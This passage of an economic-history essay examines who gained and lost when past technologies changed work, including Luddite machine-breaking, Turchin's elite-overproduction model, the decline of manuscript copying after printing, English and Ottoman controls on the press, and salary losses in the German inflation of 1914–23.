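Carl Benedikt Frey, an economist at Oxford, gives rulers a larger role. In *The Technology Trap* (2019), he distinguishes machines that replace workers from machines that help them do more, and argues that for most of history rulers had good reason to obstruct the first kind. A machine might eventually make the country richer, but the people it displaced could riot at once. According to a well-known story, in 1589 Elizabeth I refused William Lee a patent for his stocking frame, a knitting machine, because she feared it would turn her subjects into beggars.

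By the early nineteenth century the British government was defending the same kind of machine. In early 1812 armed men broke into a house near Nottingham and destroyed five stocking frames. The men were Luddites, textile workers who attacked machinery across the Midlands and the north. The government sent about 12,000 soldiers and made machine-breaking punishable by death. Frey argues that the government's position changed because merchants and manufacturers who profited from machines had gained influence in Parliament, and because competition with other states meant that rulers had more to fear from falling behind a foreign rival than from displaced workers.

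Transformer attributes the Luddites' failure instead to how few people shared their grievance. The textile industry employed up to a million people, but there were never more than a few thousand active Luddites. Many had served seven-year apprenticeships and were losing a protected position that unskilled workers had never had. Most other people stood to gain from cheaper cloth. The Luddites' narrow support helps explain why the revolt did not spread, but not why Parliament punished it so harshly, since few of the people who bought cheap cloth could vote. Frey's account of who had influence in Parliament explains the punishment better.

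Displaced workers in a democracy can also vote. Frey, Thor Berger and Chinchih Chen found in *Political Machinery* (2018) that Donald Trump gained more support in 2016 in American districts more exposed to industrial robots. Professionals facing AI have further advantages because, according to Transformer, they make up a larger share of the population than ever before and have great influence on politics and the media. Transformer still expects them to fail to stop it, because few groups of workers have ever blocked a technology for good. But workers can gain a great deal by delaying a technology long enough to finish their careers or win compensation.

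In *How Progress Ends* (2025), Frey warns that established firms and officials may block newcomers. He argues that decentralised societies are better at discovering new technologies, while centralised ones can be good at spreading those that already exist. He worries that AI may bring only a temporary gain if incumbents use it to automate familiar work and keep out rivals who would create new industries. A government could therefore promote the use of AI and still leave most of the benefit with a few companies.

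### When too many people compete for elite positions

Peter Turchin, who studies history with mathematical models, expects the most dangerous reaction to come from educated, ambitious people. He uses the term "elite overproduction" for a situation in which more people seek elite positions than there are positions. Some of those who miss out become what he calls counter-elites and use their skills and contacts to organise popular anger. Hong Xiuquan failed China's civil service examinations several times before he led the Taiping Rebellion, which killed tens of millions of people in the mid-nineteenth century. The abolition of the examinations in 1905 removed many elite positions at once, and Bai and Jia's finding about revolution fits Turchin's model.

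Turchin developed the theory from the work of the sociologist Jack Goldstone. In *Ages of Discord* (2016) he calculates political stress by multiplying three quantities:

political stress = popular distress × elite competition × weakness of the state.

Popular distress rises when wages fall behind the economy as a whole, and when the population is more urban and has more young adults. The state is weaker when it has more debt and fewer people trust it. Turchin measures elite competition as

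(1 ÷ ε) × E ÷ (sN),

where E is the number of elite members and aspirants, N is the population, s is the number of government posts per inhabitant, and ε is the average income of the elite relative to output per person. If the number of aspirants doubles while the posts and the elite's total income stay the same, there are twice as many people for each post and each has half as much income. Elite competition therefore rises fourfold. A technology that removed half the posts and half the income would have the same effect without adding a single aspirant. But Turchin multiplies this by popular distress, so the same surplus produces less stress when ordinary people are doing well.

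Nobody counts the people who aspire to elite positions, so Turchin uses indirect measures. The number of American lawyers tripled from about 400,000 in the mid-1970s to 1.2 million in 2011, while the population grew by 45%. In *End Times* (2023), he adds that the number of American households worth at least $10 million, in 1995 dollars, rose from 66,000 in 1983 to 693,000 in 2019. He also looks at what people pay to compete, such as tuition at Yale, and at the widening gap between the best-paid new lawyers and the rest.

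None of these figures directly shows how many people want power and cannot get it. The number of lawyers may have grown because businesses wanted more legal advice, and many rich households have no interest in politics. A researcher who counts lawyers in one period and aristocrats in another can also choose, knowingly or not, whichever measure fits a crisis that has already happened. The historian Bret Devereaux has argued that the evidence from most earlier societies is too thin to measure this.

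In 2010 Turchin predicted in *Nature* that instability in the United States and western Europe was likely to grow over the next decade, and unrest did increase. This supports his model, but stagnant wages or distrust of government might have produced the same result without a surplus of elites. Turchin does not think revolt is inevitable. He cites Britain during the Chartist campaigns for the vote and Russia in the 1860s as cases where elites accepted reforms and avoided revolution. He has warned that AI could increase the surplus by eliminating jobs for lawyers and other graduates.

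### Four disputed questions

The three views lead to different expectations about four questions.

| Question | If owners and rulers gain | If power spreads | If politics decides |
|---|---|---|---|
| Does anyone still need the workers? | Employers need fewer of them, or can easily replace them. | Buyers need them less, but gain more than the workers lose. | It depends on which machines firms and governments choose. |
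| Who controls the new tool? | A few owners or the ruler. | Many competing suppliers and users. | Whoever wins the struggle over laws, taxes and licences. |
| Do the losers revolt? | They may, but rulers can defeat or ignore them. | Few people join them, because most people benefit. | They do when they have followers and the state is weak, unless reform comes first. |
| Does organisation protect them? | Only until employers find a way round it. | It mainly delays the benefits to everyone else. | It can win them better terms or a different technology. |

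If the losers kept their bargaining power, that would count against the view that owners and rulers gain. The view that power spreads would be weakened if a few firms or officials controlled the new tool for a long time, or if ordinary people got cheaper texts and advice but no more influence over those who governed or employed them.

The view that politics decides is harder to disprove, because almost any outcome can be explained politically afterwards. The best test is to compare workers who faced the same technology but were organised to different degrees or lived under different governments. If they ended up with much the same pay and influence, politics mattered less than Acemoglu, Johnson and Frey believe. Turchin's theory needs a separate test. If impoverished graduates and officials mostly stayed loyal or withdrew from politics, a surplus of elites is a poor guide to revolt.

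## Whether scribes kept their work after printing

Many of the people who copied books around 1450 did not live by selling them. *Modes de production du livre au Moyen Age* describes monks copying as a duty, for their own library or for a prince who protected their monastery. The monastery fed them whether or not anybody wanted the books. Students copied what they needed for their studies. Historians have listed about 250 handwritten copies of the *Vocabularius Ex quo*, a Latin-German dictionary, and many of the copyists noted at the end of the text that they were students in towns such as Basel and Ulm.

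Others copied for money. The University of Paris licensed copyists and approved the sale of their work, because many copyists made mistakes and students needed exact texts. According to Slater's *Printing and the Renaissance*, the stationers who supplied the universities could not sell textbooks at first, in case students bought them up to resell at a profit, and later sold them at controlled prices. Bookshops in Florence and Paris then began selling manuscripts to the public. Lay readers wanted prayer books, saints' lives and romances in their own language, and Ramsmussen's *The transition from manuscript to printed book* argues that monks could not supply enough of them. Commercial workshops took over, split the copying into stages, and usually paid scribes by the quire, a gathering of folded sheets. Notaries, who wrote contracts, wills and court records, charged a fee for each document,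 and some also copied books.

### The part of the work that the press took over

Making a manuscript book meant copying out the text, checking it, adding coloured initials and headings, sometimes painting pictures, and binding the sheets. Printing replaced only the copying out, and only for texts that many readers wanted.

Suppose that setting a book in type and correcting the proofs takes as much labour as copying it by hand three times, and that printing each copy then takes a fiftieth of the labour of copying it by hand. Printing n copies would take as much labour as writing out 3 + 0.02n. Copying by hand would take less labour for up to three copies, and printing would take less for four or more. In 1473 Peter Schöffer of Mainz printed 400 copies of a volume of church law. On these assumptions, each would have taken about a thirty-sixth of the labour of a handwritten copy. A contract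 or a letter needs only a copy or two, so the press did not threaten the people who wrote those.

The real saving was probably larger. The humanist Benedetto Brugnoli, who lived through the change, thought twenty men could print more books in a month than a hundred could copy in a year (quoted in the historian Alexander Lee's *The war against printing*, Engelsberg Ideas). That would make a printer more than 60 times as productive as a scribe. AI Impacts' *Historic trends in book production* cites a modern estimate that the cost of a copy fell about 340-fold.

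Book prices fell much less. *Book Printing in Europe* (Leu 2017) reports that printed books at first cost about as much as manuscripts. Prices came down from around 1470, and 500 printed sheets cost about four guilders until 1480 and two by the Reformation. A journeyman in a manual trade earned about one guilder a month. If a copyist earned the same and finished two books a year, the rate Eisenstein gives, each book cost six guilders in wages alone. A 500-sheet book was large and might have taken far longer than six months to copy, so the true figure was probably higher. A copyist of plain text could therefore match the printer's price only by accepting less than a journeyman's pay. In the earlier bargaining example, a clerk in that position takes another job, if there is one.

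### Counting the manuscripts that survive

The best evidence of how much copying declined, and when, comes from manuscripts dated by their scribes, which Paul Needham's count, from History of Information, totals by five-year period.

| Years | Dated manuscripts | Percentage of the 1466–70 total |
|---|---|---|
| 1426–30 | 361 | 35 |
| 1466–70 | 1,035 | 100 |
| 1471–75 | 800 | 77 |
| 1476–80 | 531 | 51 |
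| 1481–85 | 389 | 38 |
| 1486–90 | 309 | 30 |

Manuscript copying kept growing until the late 1460s, well after Gutenberg began printing around 1450. Within the next twenty years it fell below its level of the late 1420s, but scribes were still producing manuscripts in the 1490s. In a later count of 11,458 manuscripts, Needham's *Book Production on Paper and Vellum in the fourteenth and fifteenth centuries* found 202 for 1491–93, 181 for 1494–96 and 198 for 1497–99, about as many as in a three-year period around 1420.

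Leu's estimates for the German Empire cover all manuscripts, dated or not, and show a similar fall. Scribes there made 15,000 to 20,000 manuscripts a year, and by 1490 output was less than 30% of its 1460s level. Most libraries stopped buying manuscripts after 1468. The German historian Uwe Neddermeyer studied the holdings of 1,367 libraries and about 25,000 dated manuscripts, 18,000 of them from the Empire. A steeper fall, to a fifth between 1460 and 1480, is attributed to him, but it is hard to reconcile with Needham's count, in which the total for 1476–80 is still more than half that for 1456–60.

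Most scribes did not date their work, so a change in how many did could distort the totals. Needham thinks that the fashion for dating probably spread during the fourteenth and fifteenth centuries, which would exaggerate the rise before 1470. But dating could explain the later fall only if scribes abandoned the practice just as printing expanded. Losses could also distort the totals, because owners who bought a printed edition may have discarded the old manuscript or sold it to a bookbinder for scrap. This would have destroyed more manuscripts made before 1470 than after, so the true fall may have been larger. The totals also count a thin tract the same as a Bible commentary in five volumes.

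Manuscript totals are a poor guide to scribes' employment. When a student bought a printed dictionary instead of copying one, the number of manuscripts fell, but no scribe lost a fee. The totals also leave out letters, deeds and accounts, which made up much of the paid writing.

### Where the copyists went

Copying could shrink a good deal without anyone having to leave the trade. If copyists worked for thirty years, their ages were evenly spread, and recruitment stopped in 1468, a third of them would have retired after ten years and two-thirds after twenty. Needham's totals fell by about half in the first ten years and by 70% in twenty. Retirement could therefore account for nearly all of the fall by the late 1480s, but not for its speed in the 1470s, when some copyists must have found other work or had too little. In *Industrial Conditions of the Past*, Daniel Berkeley Updike, an American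 printer and historian of type, describes a similar pattern in France, where many copyists worked until they died and were not replaced, while others had to change occupation at once.

Some scribes went into printing. Peter Schöffer had copied manuscripts in Paris before he worked with Gutenberg, and historians usually credit him with designing some of the early Mainz type. Johann Mentelin, the first printer in Strasbourg, had also been a scribe. Printers also needed correctors to read proofs, and rules that the French king approved in 1539 required Paris printers to employ competent ones. But scholars could do this work at least as well as former copyists. The writer Étienne Dolet, for example, read proofs for a printer in Lyon.

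Printing was also risky. Lee reports that of the hundred or so printing houses active in Venice up to 1490, only 23 were active in the following decade and ten survived to the end of the century. The Cretan scribe Zacharias Callierges gave up copying to become a printer, then returned to copying when his press failed. He was born around 1473, so a skilled scribe could still find customers a generation after printing reached Italy.

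Classen (2024) argues that manuscripts remained important luxuries among the upper classes. Between 1507 and 1511 a well-off cleric, Guichardus de Papia, paid for a handwritten copy of the first five books of the Bible with a commentary, because he thought the paper of the printed edition would not last. When his scribe died in 1510, he hired another to finish the work.

Few copyists can have lived on such commissions, though. In a smaller sample, Needham also separates manuscripts on paper from those on vellum, the prepared animal skin used for most luxury books. The number on vellum fell 73%, from 127 in 1466–70 to 34 in 1496–1500, and the number on paper fell 78%, so expensive copying shrank almost as fast as cheap copying. Prayer books did better than most manuscripts. Hanno Wijsman counted illustrated manuscripts from the Low Countries in a study reviewed by HNA, the association of Historians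 of Netherlandish Art. He found that production of books of hours, the prayer books of lay people, stayed fairly steady, but production of illustrated histories fell by half in the 1480s.

At first the press created work for illuminators, who painted initials and pictures, because printers left blank spaces for them to decorate. FutureLearn describes an upsurge in the illuminators' trade during the first few decades of printing. Then printers learned to do the decoration themselves. By the late 1490s more than a third of the works printed in Germany had woodcut title pages, borders or similar ornaments, according to Leu. In the Low Countries illumination still flourished around 1500, as Bibliopolis notes, about thirty years after the press arrived there.

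Printing also created new work for people who could write. An indulgence, a church certificate that remitted punishment for sins, was often a printed form with blanks for the buyer's name and the date. In 1499–1500 one printer produced 142,950 of them for the Spanish monastery of Montserrat. Stallybrass, in *Printing and the Manuscript Revolution*, argues that this trade required new kinds of scribes. But filling in a name takes little time or skill, so the work may have paid much less than copying a book. Government offered better prospects. Vassar College credits printed statutes with helping Italian cities build literate courts and bureaucracies, which needed people to keep records by hand. Copyists could have moved into these posts, but it is unclear how many did.

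Updike adds that many French copyists became writing masters, who taught handwriting, and that some became accountants. The writing masters of Paris gained their own corporation in 1570. The city's public letter-writers, many of whom kept stalls by the cemetery of the Holy Innocents, wrote letters and petitions for people who could not write. Cheap books did not reduce the need for either service. But both trades were best known long after the copyists of 1470 had died, so their later prominence is not evidence that those copyists found new work.

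### Who tried to stop the press

In *Why were there no riots of the scribes?* (1997), Neddermeyer argued that the large fall in copying provoked no revolt because most copyists belonged to a church, a monastery or a wealthy patron's household and did not depend on copying for their living. Many monks turned to other tasks, such as looking after libraries.

This explains the monks' calm better than that of the commercial scribes, who did lose income. Scribes may have found it hard to act together because they worked alone or in small workshops. Printers later employed as many as 250 men under one roof, and their workmen did revolt. In 1539 the workmen stopped printing in Lyon over food and wages, and armed strikers marched through the streets.

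The clearest protest by paid scribes came from Genoa. On 12 May 1472, according to History of Information's *Scribes in Genoa Attempt to Block Competition from Printers*, scribes and illuminators petitioned the city council against "strangers who print volumes", asking it to stop German printers from producing breviaries, missals, books of hours and grammars. The bookseller Bartolomeo Lupoto specialised in these books, which his workshop produced by hand. He soon began selling printed books with decoration added by hand. The petition did not keep the press out for long, since a printer finished a dated book in Genoa in the summer of 1474.

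Updike, by contrast, says that copyists in Paris were strong enough to keep out the press for twenty years after its invention. Their resistance isn't needed to explain the delay, since Paris got its first press in 1470, only a year after Venice, a richer commercial city with close links to Germany. Scholars at the Sorbonne brought the printers in, and the university licensed the copyists, so if the copyists did resist, their own supervisors overruled them.

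Updike relies on the French historian Mellottée, who wrote of a "frightful struggle" and said that 6,000 men did nothing but copy manuscripts in 1470 and had almost vanished a few years later. If each man copied two books a year, they would have produced 12,000 books a year, at least three-fifths of Leu's figure for the whole German Empire. If Mellottée meant Paris alone, the number is probably far too high. A sudden disappearance also contradicts Updike's own statement that there was no abrupt change from copying to printing.

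The most famous attack on the press came from Filippo de Strata, who lived in a religious house on the Venetian island of Murano. In 1473 or 1474 he asked the doge, Venice's head of state, to suppress printing. History of Information's *Scribe Filippo de Strata's Polemic Against Printing* gives the text in translation. Filippo wrote that printers had driven him and other reputable scribes from their homes, and that "a true writer dies of hunger". He also praised writing as something that "brings in gold for us".

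Filippo voiced the grievances of a paid copyist, but Lee describes him as the son of a wealthy family who joined a religious order young and spent most of his adult life in a convent. He sent the doge a book he had written out himself, hoping for a gift or reward. The authorities ignored his attack, much of which concerned other matters, such as careless editions, ignorant teachers and the effect of Ovid's love poetry on the young. He probably described a real loss of income among Venetian scribes, though he exaggerated it, and there is no sign that they had asked him to speak for them.

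Johannes Trithemius, the abbot of Sponheim in Germany, wrote *De laude scriptorum* ("In Praise of Scribes") in 1492 mainly for Benedictine monks, not on behalf of paid copyists. He urged the monks to keep copying, even from printed books, and argued that a text on vellum could last a thousand years, but one on paper two hundred at best. His plan would have brought no income to commercial scribes, and monks who copied without wages could even have competed with them. He did not oppose printing. He had the treatise printed in 1494, and a press in Mainz issued fourteen of his works in nineteen editions. Needham doubts that the monks ever carried out the plan. Trithemius did give a professional scribe some work by commissioning a fine vellum copy of his own printed tracts.

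### Whether copying collapsed

The copying of books by hand collapsed, with output falling by about 70% in twenty years. A copyist earning an ordinary craftsman's wage could no longer match the printer's price. Readers bought far more books than before, but this did not save the copyists' jobs, because printers could meet the extra demand without them.

There is no good evidence that work collapsed for scribes as a group. Monks kept their living, notaries kept most of their work, and some copyists found jobs in printing, teaching or administration. But ordinary copyists seldom left any record of their later lives, and the success of Peter Schöffer and Johannes Mentelin, scribes who became printers, is a poor guide to what happened to them.

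If contracts and account books showed what scribes received for each quire between 1450 and 1500, historians could compare it with the pay of masons or tailors in the same town. That would show whether the scribes who remained in the trade had to accept less. Tax lists that give occupations might show what happened to those who left. A historian could take everyone listed as a scribe in 1465 and look for the same names in 1475 and 1485. If most reappeared as notaries, teachers or printers and paid as much tax as before, the loss of copying did them little lasting harm. Where scribes had a guild, its registers would show how many apprentices joined each year, and so whether the trade shrank because nobody entered it or because working scribes had to leave.

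## Who controlled printing and who gained from it

A copyist needed little more than pens, ink, something to write on and a text to copy, and often already had a customer for the book. A printer had to pay for everything before looking for buyers. Presses were relatively cheap, Lee writes in Engelsberg Ideas, but a set of metal type could be extremely expensive, and paper and labour also cost a great deal. Few craftsmen had that much money. Gutenberg borrowed 1,600 guilders from Johann Fust, a Mainz financier. This was more than 130 years' pay for a journeyman, who earned about a guilder a month. In 1455 Fust sued for his money and largely won. Gutenberg lost most of his equipment, and Fust then ran a printing business with Peter Schöffer, the former scribe.

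Printing shifted bargaining power over book production from people who could write to people who could pay for an edition and wait for it to sell. A typesetter could leave an employer whose terms he disliked, as a scribe could leave a patron, but he could not set up on his own without type, paper and credit.

The law seldom kept people out of printing. In most places no guild controlled the trade, and Erasmus joked that it was easier to become a printer than a baker. At first, secrecy limited competition. *Printing and Protestants* (Rubin 2012) explains that casting type required a particular mix of metals, which a small group of printers kept to themselves. Gutenberg and his assistants had no rivals for about a decade. Later the difficulty was distribution. Books were expensive to transport, so most works spread when printers in other towns reprinted them. Publishers who could sell over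 long distances had a great advantage. Anton Koberger of Nuremberg, one of the most successful, dealt with booksellers in Paris, Venice and Vienna.

Owning a press did not guarantee a profit. If an edition of 400 copies cost 200 guilders and each copy sold for one guilder, the printer would break even on the 200th sale. If a rival brought out the same text and the price fell by a quarter, the printer would have to sell 267. Early printers had no copyright, and a rival could steal the proofs and publish first. Many Venetian presses went bankrupt in a crisis in 1472–73, a few years after printing reached the city, and few of the city's early printing houses survived the century. Some of those that disappeared may have moved away rather than failed, since early printers often travelled in search of customers. Even so, most of the first owners did not gain lasting control of printing.

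### Cheaper books and new ideas

In LSE Business Review, Jeremiah Dittmar and Skipper Seabold summarised their research on the prices of manuscripts and printed books. The average price fell by 2.4% a year for more than a century after Gutenberg, or by 1.7% after they allowed for differences in content and appearance. Over a hundred years, those rates amount to falls of about 91% and 82%. Readers took much of the gain where printers competed. When another printing firm set up in a city, prices there fell by 25%, and by more if the city had previously had only one firm.

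Some professors gained as well. Before printing, the median professor at an Italian university earned about as much as a skilled worker. Salaries rose sharply after presses reached Italy, most of all in scientific fields such as anatomy and astronomy. Dittmar and Seabold think that print gave scholars a larger market for their ideas and changed how they made their reputations. If so, the press increased demand for professors' work while replacing copyists. The timing fits, but rulers who competed for famous scholars might have raised salaries anyway.

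Competition also affected what printers published, because printers who had driven down one another's prices needed something different to sell. Dittmar and Seabold classified religious works as more Protestant or more Catholic by the wording of their titles, which were long and descriptive in this period. Protestant ideas spread further in cities where several printers were competing just before 1517, when Martin Luther circulated his 95 theses against Church practices.

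Such cities were probably also larger and more literate, which could explain the result even if competition had no effect. Dittmar and Seabold therefore looked at chance events, such as a printer's sudden death, that changed local competition for reasons unrelated to the townspeople's religion. The pattern held in these cases too. This is good evidence that competition changed what printers published, but weaker evidence about what readers believed.

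### Whether printing towns turned Protestant

Luther's thirty publications between 1517 and 1520 sold more than 300,000 copies. Protestant pamphlets usually had about eight pages, so they were cheap and easy to hide, and literate people read them aloud to those who couldn't read. The book historians Febvre and Martin nevertheless dismissed the idea that the press gave birth to the Reformation as "ridiculous". Rubin tested the idea by asking whether cities with a press by 1500 were more likely to become Protestant.

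In a simple comparison, cities with a printing press were slightly less likely to be Protestant than cities without one. Printers set up near their customers, and the Church was one of the largest, so cities with bishops attracted presses. Those cities also tended to stay Catholic. After Rubin controlled for bishops, population, self-government and location, having a press made no clear difference by 1530, but it raised the chance of being Protestant by 9.4 percentage points in 1560 and 11 points in 1600.

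He suspected that these figures were too low, because he had no record of how many people in each city could read before printing. He therefore used distance from Mainz, where Gutenberg had worked, to predict which cities would have a press, and compared cities using those predictions. If being near Mainz affected a city's religion only through printing, this comparison removes the effect of anything else that attracted printers. The estimates rose to 52.1 points for 1530, 43.6 for 1560 and 28.7 for 1600. The published version, Rubin (2014), puts the effect in 1600 at 29 points or more.

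That condition is hard to meet. Rubin allowed for distance from Wittenberg and Zürich, where Luther and Zwingli preached, and found that distance from Mainz did not predict which cities had bishops or governed themselves. But towns near Mainz may have differed in ways that nobody recorded, such as how much news their merchants brought home. The estimates also depend on the statistical model. In one alternative that Rubin reports, the effect for 1600 is negative, though too imprecise to mean much. It seems reasonable to believe that presses helped the Reformation in its first decades, but unwise to rely on the figure of 52 points.

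A press was not enough by itself to make a city Protestant. Cologne was one of the main printing centres in Germany and remained Catholic. Most of the variation in Rubin's data comes from the Holy Roman Empire, the federation of mainly German states, and Pettegree and Hall, in *Reformation and the Book*, doubt that the Empire is a reliable guide to other countries. Within the Empire, the local lord often chose the religion. *Adopting a new religion* (2017) finds that lords converted more readily when a strong neighbour had already done so, because the emperor was then less likely to punish them. It gives more weight to these calculations than to the supply of preachers or Protestant ideas.

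### How princes gained from the Reformation

Lords had a great deal to gain. *Religious Competition and Reallocation* (Cantoni, Dittmar and Yuchtman 2017) explains their gains with the same bargaining logic as the earlier example of the clerk's wage. A ruler who wanted religious approval could once get it only from the Catholic Church, which demanded land, tax exemptions and political influence in return. Protestant theologians gave him an outside option. They first proposed to spend monastic wealth on pastors, schools and the poor, but they needed the princes' protection and gradually conceded more of the wealth to them.

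By 1600 the number of monasteries near towns in Protestant territories had fallen by more than two-thirds. Lords enriched themselves from Church property in 16 of the 18 territories that Cantoni and colleagues examined. In Hesse the ruler took 40% of the monastic wealth, and his income from monastery lands equalled a seventh of state revenue by 1565. Count Enno II of East Frisia turned one monastery into a summer residence and another into a home for his brother. Some monks received compensation. Württemberg offered pensions of 25 guilders a year, about what a skilled worker earned in 254 days.

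To see how this changed careers and building, Cantoni and colleagues compared universities and territories that became Protestant with those that stayed Catholic, before and after 1517.

| Outcome | Average before the Reformation | Change in Protestant places relative to Catholic ones |
|---|---|---|
| Graduates whose first job was in the Church | 57% | 11 to 13 points lower in 1520–49 |
| Graduates whose first job was in administration | 10% | 5 points higher in 1520–49, but statistically uncertain |
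| Degrees in theology | 6% | 4.5 points lower in 1520–49 |
| New secular buildings per territory in a decade | 2.2 | 1.5 more in 1550–99 |
| New palaces and administrative buildings per territory in a decade | 1.4 | 0.7 more in 1550–99 |

Graduates of the two groups of universities had followed similar paths before 1517, so the later gap probably reflects the Reformation. The building figures needed more adjustment because the territories already differed before 1510. Wars of religion do not explain the growth in secular building, since military building did not increase. Relabelling Church hospitals and schools as secular does not explain it either, because most of the growth was in palaces and government buildings. Competition between religions seems to have helped Catholic lords too. After 1550, Catholic towns near Protestant ones put up nearly as many secular buildings as Protestant towns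 did, while those further away put up far fewer.

This evidence doesn't isolate the effect of the press, because graduates were already moving towards secular jobs before Luther and printing was only one of several causes of the Reformation. The results do show who gained when the Church lost its monopoly, and neither scribes nor printers received the monasteries.

### The crown and the Stationers' Company

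Rulers who had benefited from printed attacks on Rome did not want printers to attack them next. They could offer printers protection from rivals by granting a privilege, the sole right to print a particular book or even to print at all. Venice gave its first printer, Johannes of Speyer, a five-year monopoly in 1469. He died within months and the monopoly lapsed, which helped Venice's book trade become the most competitive in Europe.

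In England the crown made a bargain with the whole London book trade. The Stationers' Company had begun in 1403 as a guild of scribes, illuminators, bookbinders and booksellers. In 1557 Queen Mary, a Catholic who wanted to suppress Protestant books, gave it a royal charter. With few exceptions, only members could now print in England, and the Company's officers could search printers' premises and seize illegal books. A member who entered a title in the Company's register gained the sole right to print it. The charter gave the stationers a monopoly and let the crown police printing without paying for it. Mary's Protestant successor, Elizabeth, confirmed it in 1559.

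A 1586 decree confined printing to London, except for one press each at Oxford and Cambridge, and required a senior churchman to approve most books. A 1637 decree limited London to twenty master printers. If an extra firm lowered prices as much in London as Dittmar and Seabold found elsewhere, these limits made books much more expensive.

Profits were uneven among the members because a few held royal patents for the books that sold best, including Bibles and schoolbooks. In the early 1580s John Wolfe, a printer who belonged to the Fishmongers' Company, led poorer men in printing these books without permission, and compared himself to Luther. The Stationers admitted him and gave him a share of the work, and he later became the officer who hunted down illegal presses. Ordinary workmen also won some protection in 1587, when the Stationers limited most editions to 1,250 or 1,500 copies from one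 setting of type, so that compositors would have to set a popular book again. In the long run the booksellers gained most, because they owned the rights to the texts and could choose among printers.

The Company never managed to stop secret presses or smuggled books, and its control broke down for a time in the early 1640s, when king and Parliament were at odds. Parliament soon brought licensing back, and it ended for good only in 1695, when Parliament let the law expire, partly because members objected to the stationers' monopoly. The arrangement had lasted, with interruptions, for 138 years. Printers then set up in provincial towns. If cheap copying spreads power by itself, the long delay in England needs explaining.

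### The late start of Ottoman printing

Jewish printers were producing Hebrew books in Istanbul in the 1490s, but the first press for Ottoman Turkish, which used Arabic script, opened only in the late 1720s. Coşgel, Miceli and Rubin (2010) argue in *The Political Economy of Mass Printing* that the sultans held printing back because it threatened the religious scholars who persuaded people to obey them and pay taxes. By the time Gutenberg began printing, European rulers relied less on religious approval, so they had less reason to interfere.

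Suppose a sultan's subjects produce 100 and he collects 20% of it. If printing raises production to 110 but weakens the scholars so much that he can collect only 15%, his revenue falls from 20 to 16.5. He is better off without the press, although his subjects would be richer with it. In the model, the ruler's revenue is

β₀S₀θe^(γθ),

where S₀ is what society produces without the new technology, β₀ is the share the ruler would collect if his legitimacy did not change, and θ measures how productively people may use the technology, starting from 1 for no use at all. The effect on legitimacy is γ, which is negative if the technology undermines the ruler. Allowing more use raises his revenue as long as 1 + γθ is positive. If the most productive use is θ = 2, he leaves the technology alone when γ is above −0.5 and bans it when γ is below −1. In between, he permits it only up to θ = −1/γ.

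The model explains why the Ottomans adopted firearms quickly, since firearms strengthened the army and helped the sultan collect revenue. Their terms for accepting printing also resemble a partial restriction. *Reconsidering the Role of Ulema and Scribal Actors in the Ottoman Transition* (Başaran, 2023) describes the ruling by the empire's chief religious authority on the press that İbrahim Müteferrika founded in 1727. The ruling excluded books on Islamic law, theology, the interpretation of the Quran and the sayings of the Prophet, and assigned three judges to check the texts for mistakes.

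Schwartz (2017), in *Did Ottoman Sultans Ban Print?*, treats the claim, common among historians, that two earlier sultans banned printing outright as a rumour that began in early modern Europe and that nineteenth-century Ottomans and twentieth-century historians later adopted. In a passage quoted in Marginal Revolution's *Did Ottoman Sultans ban print?* (2023), she argues that the surviving sources do not support the claim, and that European scholars were looking for an explanation of what they saw as Ottoman inadequacy. Pearse (2009), in *Printing banned by Islam?*, reproduces an early European report that the Turks thought their scriptures would no longer be scriptures if printed. The report describes reluctance but does not mention a decree.

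Coşgel and colleagues' argument does not depend on a formal ban, since a ruler can discourage a trade in other ways. The slow spread of printing after 1727 is harder for them to explain. In his decree, the sultan listed as many as ten benefits of printing and predicted that books would become numerous, but Ayalon, in *The Arabic Print Revolution*, dates the real beginning of printing in Turkish and Arabic to the nineteenth century. Copying by hand remained the usual method until late in that century, according to *The Order and Disorder of Communication*. Permission was evidently not enough, and many readers may have been content with manuscripts. However, most books printed in Europe before 1500 were religious, and the ruling kept Müteferrika out of much of that market. Without better evidence of what Ottoman readers would have bought, it is hard to say how much the restrictions mattered.

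Scribes play a minor part in the dispute. Coşgel and colleagues repeat the doubtful story that the scribes of Paris kept out the press for twenty years, but in their account the sultan protects religious scholars for their influence and has no particular interest in copyists' wages. Başaran found that scholars and calligraphers worked in the Ottoman presses. Correctors there prepared texts much as scribes had. Mehmed Esad Efendi, a scholar whose father had headed the booksellers' guild, became director of the state's printing in 1831. His grievance was the money and positions that foreigners received there. However, people who hated printing were unlikely to take jobs at a press, and most of this evidence is from the nineteenth century, so it cannot show what scribes thought in 1550.

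### Old gatekeepers and new ones

Before printing, patrons, universities and the Church decided what people could read. Copyists, who lost work to the press, had seldom made those decisions. In Protestant Germany the Church lost this power, along with much of its property and many of its jobs for graduates. Princes and Protestant clergy took its place. In England the crown and a company of booksellers and printers controlled the trade. Many Ottoman religious scholars kept their authority over texts by helping to run the presses.

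Competition among printers made books cheap and made Luther hard to silence, since a work suppressed in one city could be printed in another. But it does not explain who governed afterwards. Venice published more books than any German city and stayed Catholic. Luther had competing printers, but he also had a prince, the Elector of Saxony, who was willing to protect him from the emperor. Where a single ruler could bargain with a single company of printers, as in London, press owners had good reason to help with censorship.

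## Who lost and who gained pay in the German inflation

Between 1914 and 1923 prices in Germany rose so fast that many senior officials, doctors, lawyers and chemists lost more than half their real income. No machine replaced them, and the state employed more officials after the war than before it. The inflation is therefore evidence about what happens when educated workers lose pay and status, not about the effects of automation.

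The government covered part of its spending by issuing paper money. The Reichsbank, Germany's central bank, had about 2.6 billion marks in circulation in 1913, 22 billion at the end of 1918 and 400 quintillion in November 1923. By the official index, the cost of living was about 8 times its pre-war level in February 1920, 685 times in December 1922 and more than a trillion times in December 1923. The inflation ended after a new currency, the rentenmark, came into use in November 1923. One rentenmark was worth a trillion of the old marks.

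The International Labour Office's *The Workers Standard of Life in Countries with Depreciated Currency* (1925) measured inflation's effect on pay, mainly for manual workers but also for state officials and bank staff. Heiler's *Die Verelendung des Mittelstandes* ("The Impoverishment of the Middle Class", 1925) examined educated workers in more detail for the Bavarian Statistical Office.

### Why salaries fell behind prices

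Prices rose every day, but employers raised pay only at intervals. In early 1921 most pay agreements ran for three to six months, and by mid-1923 few lasted longer than a fortnight. Negotiators relied on the official cost-of-living index, which until September 1923 came out once a month and reflected prices more than a fortnight old.

Employees therefore lost buying power even when a new agreement fully made up for past price rises. If an employer restores a salary's buying power on the first of the month and prices then double steadily by the end, an employee who spends evenly gets only 72% of the goods the salary was meant to buy. If prices rise tenfold, the employee gets only 39%. In August 1923 living costs averaged almost sixteen times their July level. People learned to spend their pay at once, but they could not stock up on perishable food such as milk.

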